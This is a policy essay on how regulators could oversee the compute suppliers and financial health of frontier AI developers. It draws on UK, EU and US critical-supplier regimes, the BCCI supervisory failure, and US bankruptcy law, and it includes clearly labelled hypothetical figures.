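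Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, each of the regulators can direct a critical supplier to do, or stop doing, anything the regulator considers necessary to advance its objectives. An urgent direction can take effect immediately, though the supplier can challenge it before a tribunal. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, the supplier is generally not liable for damages for obeying it.

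The regulators' penalties are weaker. The part of the Act on critical suppliers doesn't give regulators the power to fine a supplier. They can criticise it publicly, restrict its work for financial firms or ban it from serving them. But before imposing a ban, a regulator must be satisfied that the ban won't threaten financial stability, and the Treasury designated the supplier because losing its services could threaten that stability. The regulators could more credibly threaten to ban new contracts than to cut off existing customers.

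### The EU and American versions

The European authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical on 18 November 2025. They started with financial firms' registers of technology contracts and gave each supplier a chance to respond before deciding, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also includes data-centre and network companies.

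One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with turnover of $365 billion a year, or $1 billion a day, could pay up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over six months.

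That penalty does not apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept it or explain why it won't, and the authority can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The European regime has a similar weakness to the British one, because the toughest sanction also hurts the customers it is meant to protect.

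The Bank Service Company Act is simpler. It lets federal examiners inspect certain work that a company does for an American bank, such as bookkeeping or data processing, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

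The Act's main advantage is speed, because examiners don't have to wait for anyone to designate a supplier. But they can examine only what the supplier does for banks. They could look at the systems Amazon runs for a bank, but they would have no reason under the Act to ask about the chips Amazon rents to Anthropic.

### Why these regimes don't protect AI developers

British regulators oversee only the important services that a critical supplier provides to the financial sector, as the government explained in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If a fault at Amazon stopped Anthropic from training models but didn't affect any bank, these regulators would have little reason to intervene, even if Anthropic lost weeks of work.

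BlackRock, which invests in AI data centres and is now designated a critical supplier, is an even clearer example. In November it told the Treasury's audience about Aladdin, its platform that financial institutions use to manage investments. The regulators oversee particular services such as Aladdin, so designation gives them no general right to examine BlackRock's data-centre investments.

The British regime covers suppliers' finances as well as outages. The regulators consider a supplier's "financial viability and financial resilience" as part of its risks, and the supplier must manage any financial risk that could affect its important services. The regulators may also check that it has enough money to keep helping customers while they move elsewhere after a contract ends. If a neocloud with large debts became important to British banks, the regulators could ask it about those debts.

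The regulators would still have much less power over a supplier's finances than a prudential supervisor has over a bank's. When they consulted on the rules, four respondents asked for a separate rule requiring suppliers to keep adequate financial resources, and two wanted suppliers to prepare for resolution. In Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *PS16/24* (2024), the regulators rejected both ideas because their other requirements already covered the subject. They also acknowledged that no resolution regime exists for these suppliers, which limits how far they can make a supplier prepare for resolution. A supplier must try to reduce the harm its insolvency would do, but it doesn't have to hold a set amount of capital or cash.

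Designating a developer might reveal more about its suppliers than designating another cloud company would. If enough British financial firms came to rely on Claude, the Treasury could designate Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to identify the companies essential to its service for those firms and manage the risk that one of them failed. The regulators could also ask about Anthropic's finances. But the designation would cover the compute that runs Claude for financial customers, and not necessarily the compute that trains the next model. The regulators also couldn't give orders to a neocloud that hadn't itself been designated.

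### What a law for AI suppliers would need

No government is known to have created a designation regime for the suppliers of AI developers. A legislature could adapt the British one, but it would need a different test, perhaps based on how much of a developer's compute a company provides and how long the developer would take to replace it. If the law covered any company that provided at least 20 per cent and would take more than six months to replace, the hypothetical neocloud could qualify even if no bank had used it. The test would also have to include companies that own chips but don't run a cloud service, such as AI XPV.

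The regulator would need to know when the supplier's debts fall due, which lenders have claims on which chips, and who has guaranteed what. British regulators can demand only information that they reasonably need for their functions under the regime. A version of the regime for AI would therefore have to make overseeing a supplier's ability to fund itself part of the regulator's job.

A regulator would also need a way to make lenders wait before enforcing their claims. A British-style direction could order a neocloud to keep its machines running, but it would bind only the neocloud, so a lender with a claim on the chips could presumably still enforce that claim.

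Suppose the neocloud receives $1.8 billion a month from the developer, spends $600 million a month on electricity, staff and buildings, and owes its lenders $1.5 billion a month, leaving it $300 million short each month. If the law stopped the lenders from seizing the chips for three months, they would still receive $1.2 billion a month and would be owed $900 million at the end. That may be better for them than shutting down machines that are earning money. But lenders would probably charge more for future loans if they expected such delays.

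A pause would not work if the developer itself had stopped paying. The legislature could require suppliers to hold three months of running costs in cash, which would be $1.8 billion here. A neocloud already struggling to borrow would then have less to spend on the chips its customers need.

### Know-your-customer checks and other duties

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that companies renting out AI chips take on duties like those of banks, which must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Providers would check the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. Egan and Heim saw this as more flexible than export controls on the chips, since a provider can cut off a customer at any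 time, while exported chips are hard for a government to get back.

Heim and colleagues went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposing that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers told regulators, and restrict or cut off customers that broke the rules.

Their proposal depends on providers being able to monitor customers without reading their code or data. Heim and colleagues argued that providers can tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute it has used, from information they mostly already have. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips that can each perform a million billion operations a second, and uses them at 40 per cent of that speed. After about 145 days, it would reach 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that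 US federal and Californian rules have used to identify the most powerful models. The provider could calculate this from the number of chips, how heavily they were used and for how long.

Governments have adopted little of this. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on executive orders from 2021 and 2023, the second of which called for the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, while the rule was still unfinished.

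California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train the most powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The transparency law that California passed the following year imposes duties on developers and has no such requirements for cluster operators.

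American policy has since concentrated on keeping compute from foreign adversaries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model on behalf of a China-based company for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. The bill then still needed the Senate's approval.

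The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already places duties directly on cloud and data-centre companies, whether their customers are banks, hospitals or AI developers. Larger providers must plan for disruptions, manage risks from their own suppliers and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. These duties could help an AI developer more than a regime designed for banks would. But NIS2 covers security and continuity of service, so a provider doesn't have to report that it may miss a loan payment.

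Know-your-customer checks would also do little about financial dependence. Egan and Heim wanted to help the government detect customers it might not know about, but it already knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train large models. A regulator might learn from compute records that a developer had suddenly lost capacity. The records would be less useful for finding out whether the developer had cut safety research, because a provider that sees only how busy the chips are probably can't tell a safety experiment from any other.

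A more relevant duty would require a provider to warn the regulator when it might fail to deliver promised compute. The developer would then no longer depend on the neocloud's goodwill or on press reports for early news of a problem.

### Competitors, secrets and suppliers abroad

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the developers they supply. If the law made them report on those developers, they could exaggerate a problem or, as FTC staff feared with the existing partnerships, use what they learned to improve their own products.

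A regulator could reduce this danger by asking providers only for facts, such as the number of chips in use, and comparing them with the developer's figures. The law could also bar a provider's reporting staff from sharing the information with its model developers, and let only the regulator decide whether to cut off a customer. A provider may also be too lenient. SpaceXAI, for example, has a strong reason not to report anything that might interrupt Anthropic's payments.

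Confidentiality is a harder problem, because developers treat details of their computing as trade secrets and a database covering every developer would attract competitors and foreign spies. Storing only totals would help, but even a total could reveal that a developer had started training a large new model.

Suppliers raised similar objections in Britain. One respondent to the consultation asked whether the duty to inform regulators could conflict with contracts that restrict what a supplier reveals about its customers. Others wanted a fixed list of what the regulators could request, or a rule that a foreign authority must agree before a supplier hands over information it has given that authority. The regulators refused to limit their legal powers in this way, although they recognised that some foreign laws might prevent disclosure and said they could ask the foreign authority directly.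 An AI law could settle the contract question by stating that a legally required report does not breach a confidentiality clause.

Suppliers abroad are difficult to oversee even when the law covers them. British regulators can apply their rules to designated companies based overseas, as JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties* points out, and can demand information from other companies in the same group. Under DORA, financial firms may not keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU unless it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months. EU regulators need the supplier's consent to inspect its premises outside the EU, and the foreign authority can object.

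Most of the big cloud companies on the two lists appear through a European subsidiary. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported concerns that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers. The limits would matter more for AI, because the American parent is likely to make the decisions about a developer's compute. A British AI regulator could forbid a developer from using an uncooperative American neocloud, but the ban would cause the loss of compute that the regulator wanted to prevent.

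The US government has much more leverage over the data centres in Texas and Ohio that OpenAI uses or plans to use. It could require their owners to report financial trouble as a condition of operating there, without a foreign government's help. But Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Bank Service Company Act covers only what such companies do for banks.

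## How can authorities share what each of them knows?

A regulator with powers over neoclouds might learn within a day that one had missed a loan payment. That would help the AI developer's safety regulator only if the first regulator could lawfully share the news and chose to. The table lists the main ways to share information, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What an authority has to do | What happens if it doesn't |
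|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Nothing | Nothing, though the other side may become less helpful |
| Memorandum of understanding | Follow an agreed procedure, usually without legal force | Complaints and embarrassment |
| Legal permission to share | Nothing; the permission protects officials who choose to share | Nothing |
| Legal duty to share | Hand over specified information, often after a specified event | A court or legislature may intervene, usually after the damage |
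| Joint database | Supply data regularly in a common format | Other users can see the gap; any penalty depends on the law behind the database |
| Supervisory college | Meet the firm's other supervisors, share information and sometimes try to reach joint decisions | Often nothing; under EU banking law, another body can settle some disputes |

Officials who share information without legal permission may be committing a crime. In Britain, someone who unlawfully discloses confidential information obtained under the main financial services act can go to prison for up to two years. The law has exceptions, called gateways, for certain recipients and purposes, but an official who could use a gateway and doesn't share the information breaks no law.

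A legal duty to share information removes an authority's choice about whether to share it. The 1997 memorandum between the Tripartite authorities had no legal force, but since the reforms that followed Northern Rock, the Bank of England has been legally required to notify the Treasury when it sees a material risk that a rescue will need public money.

The euro area's central banks share a database called AnaCredit, which covers bank loans to companies that owe a bank at least €25,000. They can use it to add up what different banks have lent to one data-centre company. It doesn't cover loans made directly by private credit funds, so it would miss much of the borrowing for AI.

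A college can range from little more than a regular meeting to a body with legal deadlines. EU supervisors of a cross-border bank have four months to try to agree on how much capital it needs. The European Banking Authority can settle a disagreement if one of them refers it in time. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes this development as soft law becoming hard law.

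### BCCI, 1972 to 1991

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a supervisory college for its last three years, yet its managers hid a huge fraud for most of that time. The holding company and one of its two main banks were incorporated in Luxembourg, and the other main bank was incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Managers in London ran most of the business, which spread to more than 60 countries. Until 1987 the group also split its audits between two firms.

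Luxembourg's regulators did not oversee the whole group, because BCCI did very little banking in Luxembourg. The Bank of England treated BCCI as a foreign bank and relied on Luxembourg's regulators. According to a 2001 judgment by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Bank of England officials objected in internal memos that BCCI's real place of business was London and that the Bank of England was effectively its main supervisor.

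American regulators knew different facts about BCCI. In the 1970s John Heimann, New York State's banking regulator, stopped a BCCI-backed purchase because he could not establish the group's true finances. He later ran the federal agency that oversees national banks. In 1981 that agency had further information about BCCI's use of front men but did not pass it to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve then allowed a group of BCCI's front men to buy an American banking company, later called First American. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown, calls the agency's failure to share the information inadvertent.

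Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain set up the college, which first met in May 1988, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. They had wanted a better view of the group for some time, and BCCI's appointment of Price Waterhouse as its sole auditor made that practical. The college met twice a year. Its members worried about BCCI's heavy lending to a few borrowers, and about the arrest of seven BCCI officials in Florida in October 1988 on drug-trafficking and money-laundering charges.

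The meetings did not make anyone responsible for the whole group. In June 1990 the Luxembourg supervisor told BCCI to leave the country within 12 to 15 months. The Cayman supervisor said that BCCI's other main bank would then have to leave the Caymans too.

By that time Price Waterhouse had told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. Kerry and Brown found that the Bank responded by agreeing to keep the group operating, under a plan made with BCCI, its auditors and its main backer, the government of Abu Dhabi. In March 1991 the Bank finally ordered a formal investigation. It received the results on 24 June, decided four days later that BCCI had to close, and went to court on 5 July.

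Lord Justice Bingham's *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992) examined the Bank of England's conduct. According to the chancellor's summary in Hansard (1992), Bingham concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg's supervisors for too long and should have pursued its leads more vigorously. He also thought that supervisors, auditors and shareholders had communicated poorly. His most important lesson was that governments should outlaw banking groups whose structure prevents supervisors from seeing how they do business.

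More sharing might not have been enough. Bingham wrote that the Bank of England had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act", according to extracts in The Independent. The Bank knew a great deal by the spring of 1990 and took more than a year to close BCCI. But Bingham also said one could only speculate about what would have happened if the Bank had done better. His inquiry was private and had no power to compel witnesses.

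### The 1992 minimum standards

In July 1992 an international group of bank supervisors tried to close the gaps that BCCI had used. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) (the committee now spells its name Basel) set four requirements:

1. A home authority must be capable of supervising the whole group, and must check the group's financial information for itself.
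2. Both the home and host authorities must consent before a bank opens in another country.
3. The home authority must have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host authority finds that any of this is missing, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The standards also treated both authorities as having accepted the usual division of responsibilities if neither questioned it. A supervisor could therefore no longer plausibly claim that it had left a group to a foreign colleague without deciding to.

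The standards were much weaker on sharing information. The committee decided that authorities would have to settle most questions about it case by case, and asked them to cooperate "on a best-efforts basis". A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the new rules contained gaps and did not significantly improve regulation. Problems in applying the standards later led the Basle Committee (1996) to publish a report with another 29 recommendations.

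The British government also planned to make banks' auditors report relevant information to the Bank of England, and in a November 1992 debate a Treasury minister supported making this a legal duty (Hansard, 1992). Blackhurst, in The Independent, describes a sombre Price Waterhouse report that went to BCCI but not to the Bank. A similar duty on an AI developer's auditors could be useful, because they must already consider whether the company can pay its bills for the next year.

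No authority would currently meet the first Basle standard for OpenAI or Anthropic. A host country could copy the fourth standard and refuse to admit a developer until its home government had appointed such an authority. The threat would be more credible against a new developer than against one whose models local hospitals and banks already used.

### Why officials withhold information

Officials may keep quiet because they fear a leak. In the spring of 1990 the Federal Reserve asked the Bank of England about BCCI's loans against First American shares. Kerry and Brown found that the Bank withheld important information because it feared a run on BCCI and wanted to protect its rescue plan, and that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The fear was reasonable, as the leak about Northern Rock's loan showed 17 years later. But people kept depositing money in BCCI,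 unaware of what the Bank had withheld.

Authorities may also put their own country's interests first. The Federal Reserve did not press for BCCI to close worldwide, partly because it needed Abu Dhabi to provide about $190 million to support First American.

Fear of blame is harder to document, because officials rarely write it down. BCCI's depositors did sue the Bank of England in 1993, and had to allege bad faith because the law protected the Bank from ordinary negligence claims. The case collapsed in 2005. An official who expects such a case might prefer not to create a record that a colleague had been warned.

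A legal duty to share wouldn't remove these motives. In Holthausen and Rønde, in *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, two economists model national supervisors who each care only about their own country and must decide whether to close a bank that operates in both. They communicate through what economists call cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and that the other side can't check. A much simpler version with invented numbers shows the problem:

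1. Host's supervisor knows the bank's chance of survival. Home's supervisor decides whether to close the bank, but knows only that any chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.
2. If the bank stays open and survives, Home gains $10 billion and Host gains $30 billion. If it stays open and fails, Home loses $30 billion and Host loses $10 billion. If it closes now, neither gains or loses anything.
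3. Home therefore wants it open only if its chance of survival is above 75 per cent. Host wants it open above 25 per cent. For the two countries together, the right minimum is 50 per cent.
4. Host has a reason to call the bank sound whenever its chance is above 25 per cent. Home knows this, so "sound" suggests an average chance of only 62.5 per cent, and Home closes the bank.

Home would close even a bank with a 95 per cent chance of survival, because Host can't prove that it is telling the truth.

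Sharing works better if the countries' interests are closer. Suppose Home would gain $20 billion or lose $30 billion, and Host would gain $30 billion or lose $20 billion. Home's minimum is now 60 per cent and Host's is 40 per cent. Banks that Host calls sound have an average chance of 70 per cent, which is above Home's minimum, so Home would keep them open. But these would include a bank with a 45 per cent chance, which the two countries together would be better off closing.

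Holthausen and Rønde also find that an international supervisor with no information of its own can sometimes make better decisions. In the first example, an official who cared equally about both countries would keep the bank open after hearing "sound", because 62.5 per cent is above 50. The official would keep some weak banks open by mistake, whereas Home would close every strong bank.

A financial supervisor that wanted an AI developer to survive might describe the developer's finances as stable, and a safety regulator in the same country that knew about this motive would discount the description. The obvious remedy is for authorities to share contracts and bank statements as well as opinions, because the other authority can check the documents.

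The bank in the model can also arrange its investments across countries to escape closure, and there is some evidence that real banks behave similarly. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, researchers report that global banking groups shifted risk in response to agreements between supervisors, which often cover only some of the countries where a group operates. An AI developer could respond similarly by renting compute in a country that had not joined an agreement.

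### Legal limits on sharing AI information

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities that apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. European authorities can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

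Article 78 therefore restricts sharing without banning it, but it doesn't require the AI Office to warn a bank supervisor about a developer. Under Article 74, national authorities checking the high-risk AI systems of certain euro-area banks should tell the European Central Bank about anything relevant to its supervision. This information concerns how banks use AI, so it would reveal little about whether a developer could pay for the compute it rents.

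In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Another law can authorise sharing, so Congress could solve much of the problem by naming the agencies that may receive a developer's compute contracts.

Bank examiners' findings are separately protected as confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve treats its findings as its own property even when they are in a bank's files, and the bank generally can't pass them on without permission. The Fed can release them to another agency, but an AI regulator would have to know enough to ask, and it might never have heard of the data-centre loan that worried the examiner.

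The results of classified safety tests are the hardest to share, because an official must have both a security clearance and a need to know the particular information. Suppose a classified test finds that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the developer postpones its release. A financial supervisor without clearance would see the sales forecast fall but couldn't learn why. The testing agency could still tell the supervisor to expect a delay of at least three months, if that fact was not itself classified. This would help the supervisor forecast the developer's cash, which depends more on the length of the delay than on the reason for it.

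### Contact between AI and financial officials in 2026

American officials have described some of their contact on AI as informal. Asked about coordination on cyber threats, Mullin, speaking for the Department of Homeland Security, said, "Scott Bessent and I talk all the time", according to FedScoop. Such conversations can be faster than formal procedures, but they may stop if one official leaves or the two fall out.

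Relations had been less smooth that spring. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "turf clash" after the release of Anthropic's Mythos, when Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. According to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), Bessent had become more involved after financial firms warned that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Both episodes concerned what a model could do to finance, and the Treasury did not get a developer's cash forecast from either.

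The proposed AI watchdog that would report to the US securities regulator could create a more lasting connection. Bessent helped to develop the plan, according to unnamed sources cited by Claims Journal (2026). The regulator would receive safety information from the watchdog and financial accounts from listed developers, but it would still need permission to combine them for any purpose beyond protecting investors.

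### A minimum shared file

Authorities would not need to share all the information they hold. The file below is an invented example, and no authority is known to use one like it. It describes the hypothetical developer after its neocloud failed and the other setbacks followed. The details about suppliers, guarantees, model weights and safety compute are newly invented for this example.

| Item | Entry |
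|---|---|
| Cash runway | 4.1 months: $18 billion in cash, with a loss of $4.4 billion a month |
| Payments due in 90 days | $20.7 billion for compute and $6 billion for everything else, before revenue of $13.5 billion |
| Top five suppliers, by share of compute | A: 40%; B: 25%; C: 20%; D: 10%; E: 5% |
| Guarantees | A chip company guarantees $10 billion of supplier B's debt |
| Default triggers | Supplier B can demand a $2 billion deposit if the developer's cash falls below $15 billion |
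| Location of model weights | United States and Ireland |
| Compute reserved for safety monitoring | 5% of the total, all at supplier E |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. Safety monitoring includes automated checks for dangerous requests and for AI agents that exceed their instructions.

Reading the entries together shows authorities what each would miss alone. The developer's cash will fall below $15 billion in about three weeks. Supplier B can then take its deposit, which shortens the runway from 4.1 months to 3.6. A financial official would probably rank supplier E last because it provides so little compute, but a safety regulator would want to protect it first. If E shut down, the developer could keep serving customers without any monitoring for misuse.

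The developer could update the file every month, and within a day of any event that might trigger a default. It should attach the contracts and bank statements behind the main figures. Regulators could compare the supplier entries with what banks and compute providers report, which would make it harder for the developer to present a failing supplier as healthy.

### The security cost of one file

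Such a file would attract spies, criminals and stock-market traders. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the American agency that supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had gained access to its emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. Some large banks reportedly then limited what they sent it electronically. A breach can therefore expose the files a supervisor already holds and lead firms to share less with it later.

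A leak could also cause the crisis the file was meant to prevent. If the developer's other suppliers learned that B could soon demand $2 billion, they would have a reason to ask for deposits first.

One well-guarded file may still be safer than many copies. If six authorities each held the whole file, and each copy had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent. A single copy might attract more attacks, but even if that raised its risk to 5 per cent, a leak would be less likely than with six copies. These percentages are invented, and a real estimate would depend on who was trying to steal the file.

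Authorities could reduce the damage by storing parts of the file separately. A security agency could hold the exact location of the weights, while a financial authority held the default triggers. Each could receive an automatic alert when, for example, a developer had less than six months of cash left, without seeing the underlying documents. But if nobody could read the whole file, the authorities would recreate the arrangement that let BCCI hide. A few named officials from the different authorities would still need to meet regularly, read it all in a secure room and leave without copies.

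## Who would run the response if an AI developer ran out of money or compute?

Under current US law, the developer's board would run the response. A bankruptcy judge would be involved only if the board or unpaid creditors went to court. No official has the job of deciding which of the developer's functions must continue. The hypothetical developer described earlier, a private American company, has $18 billion in cash and loses $4.4 billion a month, so its cash would last 4.1 months.

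### The first month

On the first day, the finance chief would tell the chief executive and the board. A private developer does not have to report its cash position to any regulator. Its lenders may find out, because loan agreements often require a borrower to warn them, and a cloud company with a seat on the board would find out with the other directors. A supplier that competes with the developer could therefore know weeks before any public authority does.

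During the first week, the board hires bankruptcy lawyers and decides what to cut, including how much of the safety research. New compute orders and hiring would probably stop first, followed by the training of the next model, because customers wouldn't notice for months. Paid services would probably stop last, since they bring in cash.

The managers might ask the White House or the Treasury for help. Officials could invite suppliers and investors to a meeting, but they couldn't order them to pay. The Federal Reserve can't design a loan to rescue a single company.

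After about three weeks, one supplier can demand the $2 billion deposit described earlier. By the end of the month, the company has $11.6 billion left, and the board has to decide when to file for bankruptcy. If it files a month later, the company will have about $7 billion to operate during the court case. If it waits until the cash runs out, the company won't be able to pay its staff or its electricity bills. But managers have a strong reason to wait, because bankruptcy often wipes out shareholders, and managers usually own shares.

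Unpaid creditors can ask a court to put an AI developer into bankruptcy, but an AI safety regulator that is owed nothing can't.

### What bankruptcy would do for the developer

The developer would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets managers keep running a company under a judge's supervision. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from the American law firm Baker Donelson, calls the intersection of AI and bankruptcy law "largely uncharted". The first prominent case, in June 2025, involved the parent of the start-up Builder.ai. It was mostly about allegations that the company had misrepresented its technology, so it did little to settle how courts would treat AI models. But the main rules of bankruptcy are old, and four of them would matter a great deal.

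A bankruptcy filing immediately triggers a stay, which stops most creditors from collecting old debts or seizing the company's property. Suppliers generally can't end a contract just because their customer has gone bankrupt. But a lender can ask the judge for permission to seize collateral that is losing value, and AI chips lose value quickly. Regulators can also keep enforcing safety laws. The stay doesn't protect the developer's suppliers, so a neocloud's lenders could still seize the neocloud's machines.

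The developer can keep or reject most contracts that both sides still have to perform, including agreements for cloud services and chips. To keep a contract, it must pay what it already owes under it and show that it can pay in future. Rejecting a contract legally counts as a breach, so the supplier can claim damages.

Suppose the developer rejects a contract that costs $1 billion a month and has three years left. The developer stops paying immediately. If the supplier finds another tenant at $700 million a month, it loses $10.8 billion over the three years. If ordinary creditors eventually receive 20 cents on the dollar, the supplier recovers about $2.2 billion of that loss.

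This right could come close to balancing the developer's books. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending earlier in 2026. If the hypothetical developer kept a third of its compute, it would pay $2.3 billion a month for that compute and $2 billion for everything else, against revenue of $4.5 billion. This would require it to stop training new models and its customers to stay with a bankrupt company. If it lost another 20 per cent of its revenue, it would be losing $700 million a month again.

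Some contracts are harder to keep. A bankrupt company generally can't force investors or lenders to provide money they promised. Baker Donelson notes that courts disagree about whether it can keep using a non-transferable licence without the owner's consent. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem for companies whose main asset is access to someone else's model. A frontier developer owns its models, but it may have licensed some of the data used to train them.

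A bankruptcy judge can promise a new lender repayment ahead of older creditors, so a company can sometimes borrow in bankruptcy even if it couldn't before. At its current rate of loss, the developer would need $26 billion to operate for six months. General Motors borrowed about $33 billion during its 2009 bankruptcy, but the money came from the American and Canadian governments. A private lender would be more willing to finance a developer that had already stopped most of its research. The lender would probably insist on a budget and a deadline for selling the business, and it might see no reason to pay for safety tests on a model that the developer no longer planned to release.

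**Asset sales.** The judge can approve a sale of the business, or parts of it, free of most old debts. Approval can come within a week of the bankruptcy filing, as it did for Lehman Brothers' North American business in 2008. But a buyer gets only what the developer owns, and Baker Donelson warns that a model's value can collapse if important engineers leave or the training data can't be transferred. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* calls training data and model weights "legally radioactive".

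### When the supplier is bankrupt

If a neocloud files for bankruptcy, the same rules let it reject the developer's contract, and the stay prevents the developer from seizing machines or taking back a deposit.

The neocloud would have the strongest incentive to reject the contract when compute is scarce. Suppose the hypothetical developer's neocloud had filed for bankruptcy with its machines still running and two years left on the contract. It could reject the contract and rent the capacity to someone else at the higher market price, for an extra $900 million a month, or $21.6 billion over the two years. The developer could claim that amount as damages, but if it recovered 20 cents on the dollar, it would receive only $4.3 billion, leaving the neocloud's other creditors $17.3 billion better off.

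The neocloud could threaten to reject the contract, without actually doing so, to get the developer to pay more. In a slump it would want to keep the contract, because it would struggle to find another tenant. It can usually put off the decision for months, unless the developer persuades the judge to set a deadline. Meanwhile, the developer would have to decide whether to pay for replacement capacity that it might not need.

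American law protects some customers of bankrupt companies. A tenant can usually stay in a building after a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, so a developer that rented a whole data centre might be able to remain there. It generally couldn't force the landlord to keep supplying power and cooling, though it could deduct the resulting losses from its rent. Customers that license software or other intellectual property can often keep using it. A developer that rents chips or buys a cloud service has neither protection.

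Another rule stops utilities from cutting off a bankrupt customer over old bills if the customer can show it will pay new ones. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) describes it as an emerging question whether AI vendors count as utilities. A developer could try the same argument about its compute providers, but only if it were bankrupt itself. The rule doesn't oblige a bankrupt utility to keep serving its customers.

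### What ordinary bankruptcy leaves unsecured

Chapter 11 is designed mainly to preserve a company's value for its creditors. It does not guarantee any of the following, though other laws might help.

| What the public needs | Why bankruptcy may not provide it | What other law might do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe custody of model weights | The company may cut security staff, and other firms may own the machines that hold the weights | Trade-secret law punishes theft; export controls can restrict transfers abroad; the EU AI Act requires protection against theft |
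| Compute for monitoring deployed models | Monitoring brings in no revenue, so a lender's budget may leave it out | State and EU AI laws still apply, but no US law clearly requires a set amount of compute |
| Safety staff | They can leave at any time, and their shares may be worthless | A judge can approve bonuses for staying, with strict limits for executives |
| Service to critical users | The developer or a buyer may drop their contracts | Some licence holders keep their rights; the Defense Production Act might let the president give certain customers priority |
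| Vetting of buyers | The judge looks mainly at the price and whether the buyer can pay | Foreign-investment review, competition law and export controls |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, chaired by the Treasury secretary, can review a foreign company's purchase of an American developer, and the president can block the purchase. A full review can take more than three months, which is most of the time the developer has left. An American buyer would not face this review, even if it had no experience securing a powerful model. Competition officials would review a large purchase, but they normally have only 15 days to review a bankruptcy sale unless they ask for more information.

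Bankruptcy law has safeguards for selling personal data that it lacks for selling dangerous AI models. If a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal data in breach of its privacy policy, the court must first have an independent ombudsman appointed and consider whether the sale would break other laws. Baker Donelson describes how this worked in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the company's founder. The court also held that state privacy laws still applied. A state could argue by analogy that a buyer of model weights must obey its AI laws, but nobody would have a duty to tell the judge how the model could be misused.

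A safety regulator might be helped by a 1986 US Supreme Court ruling that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated waste oil in violation of state laws that protected the public from an identified hazard. The regulator could make the same argument about a developer that stopped guarding or monitoring a dangerous model, but only if a law clearly required the guarding or monitoring.

A hospital that runs a licensed copy of a model on its own machines could probably keep using it. But most customers reach models over the internet and would be in a weaker position. Baker Donelson suggests that customers negotiate for a third party to hold a copy of the weights and release it if the developer becomes insolvent. This would create another copy for thieves to target, and a hospital that received the weights would still need enough chips and expertise to run a frontier model.

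### What a resolution plan would add

The Key Attributes are the international standard for bank resolution, meaning the managed failure of a bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, drew them up after the 2008 crisis. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains that the standard covers the powers authorities should have, the plans they should make for each important firm, and regular checks on whether the plans would work.

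The largest international banks also have crisis management groups. Each group brings together the bank's home authorities and the main foreign ones before the bank is in trouble, and a written agreement sets out their roles and how they will share information. A crisis management group exists specifically to prepare for the bank's failure, unlike the college that oversaw BCCI.

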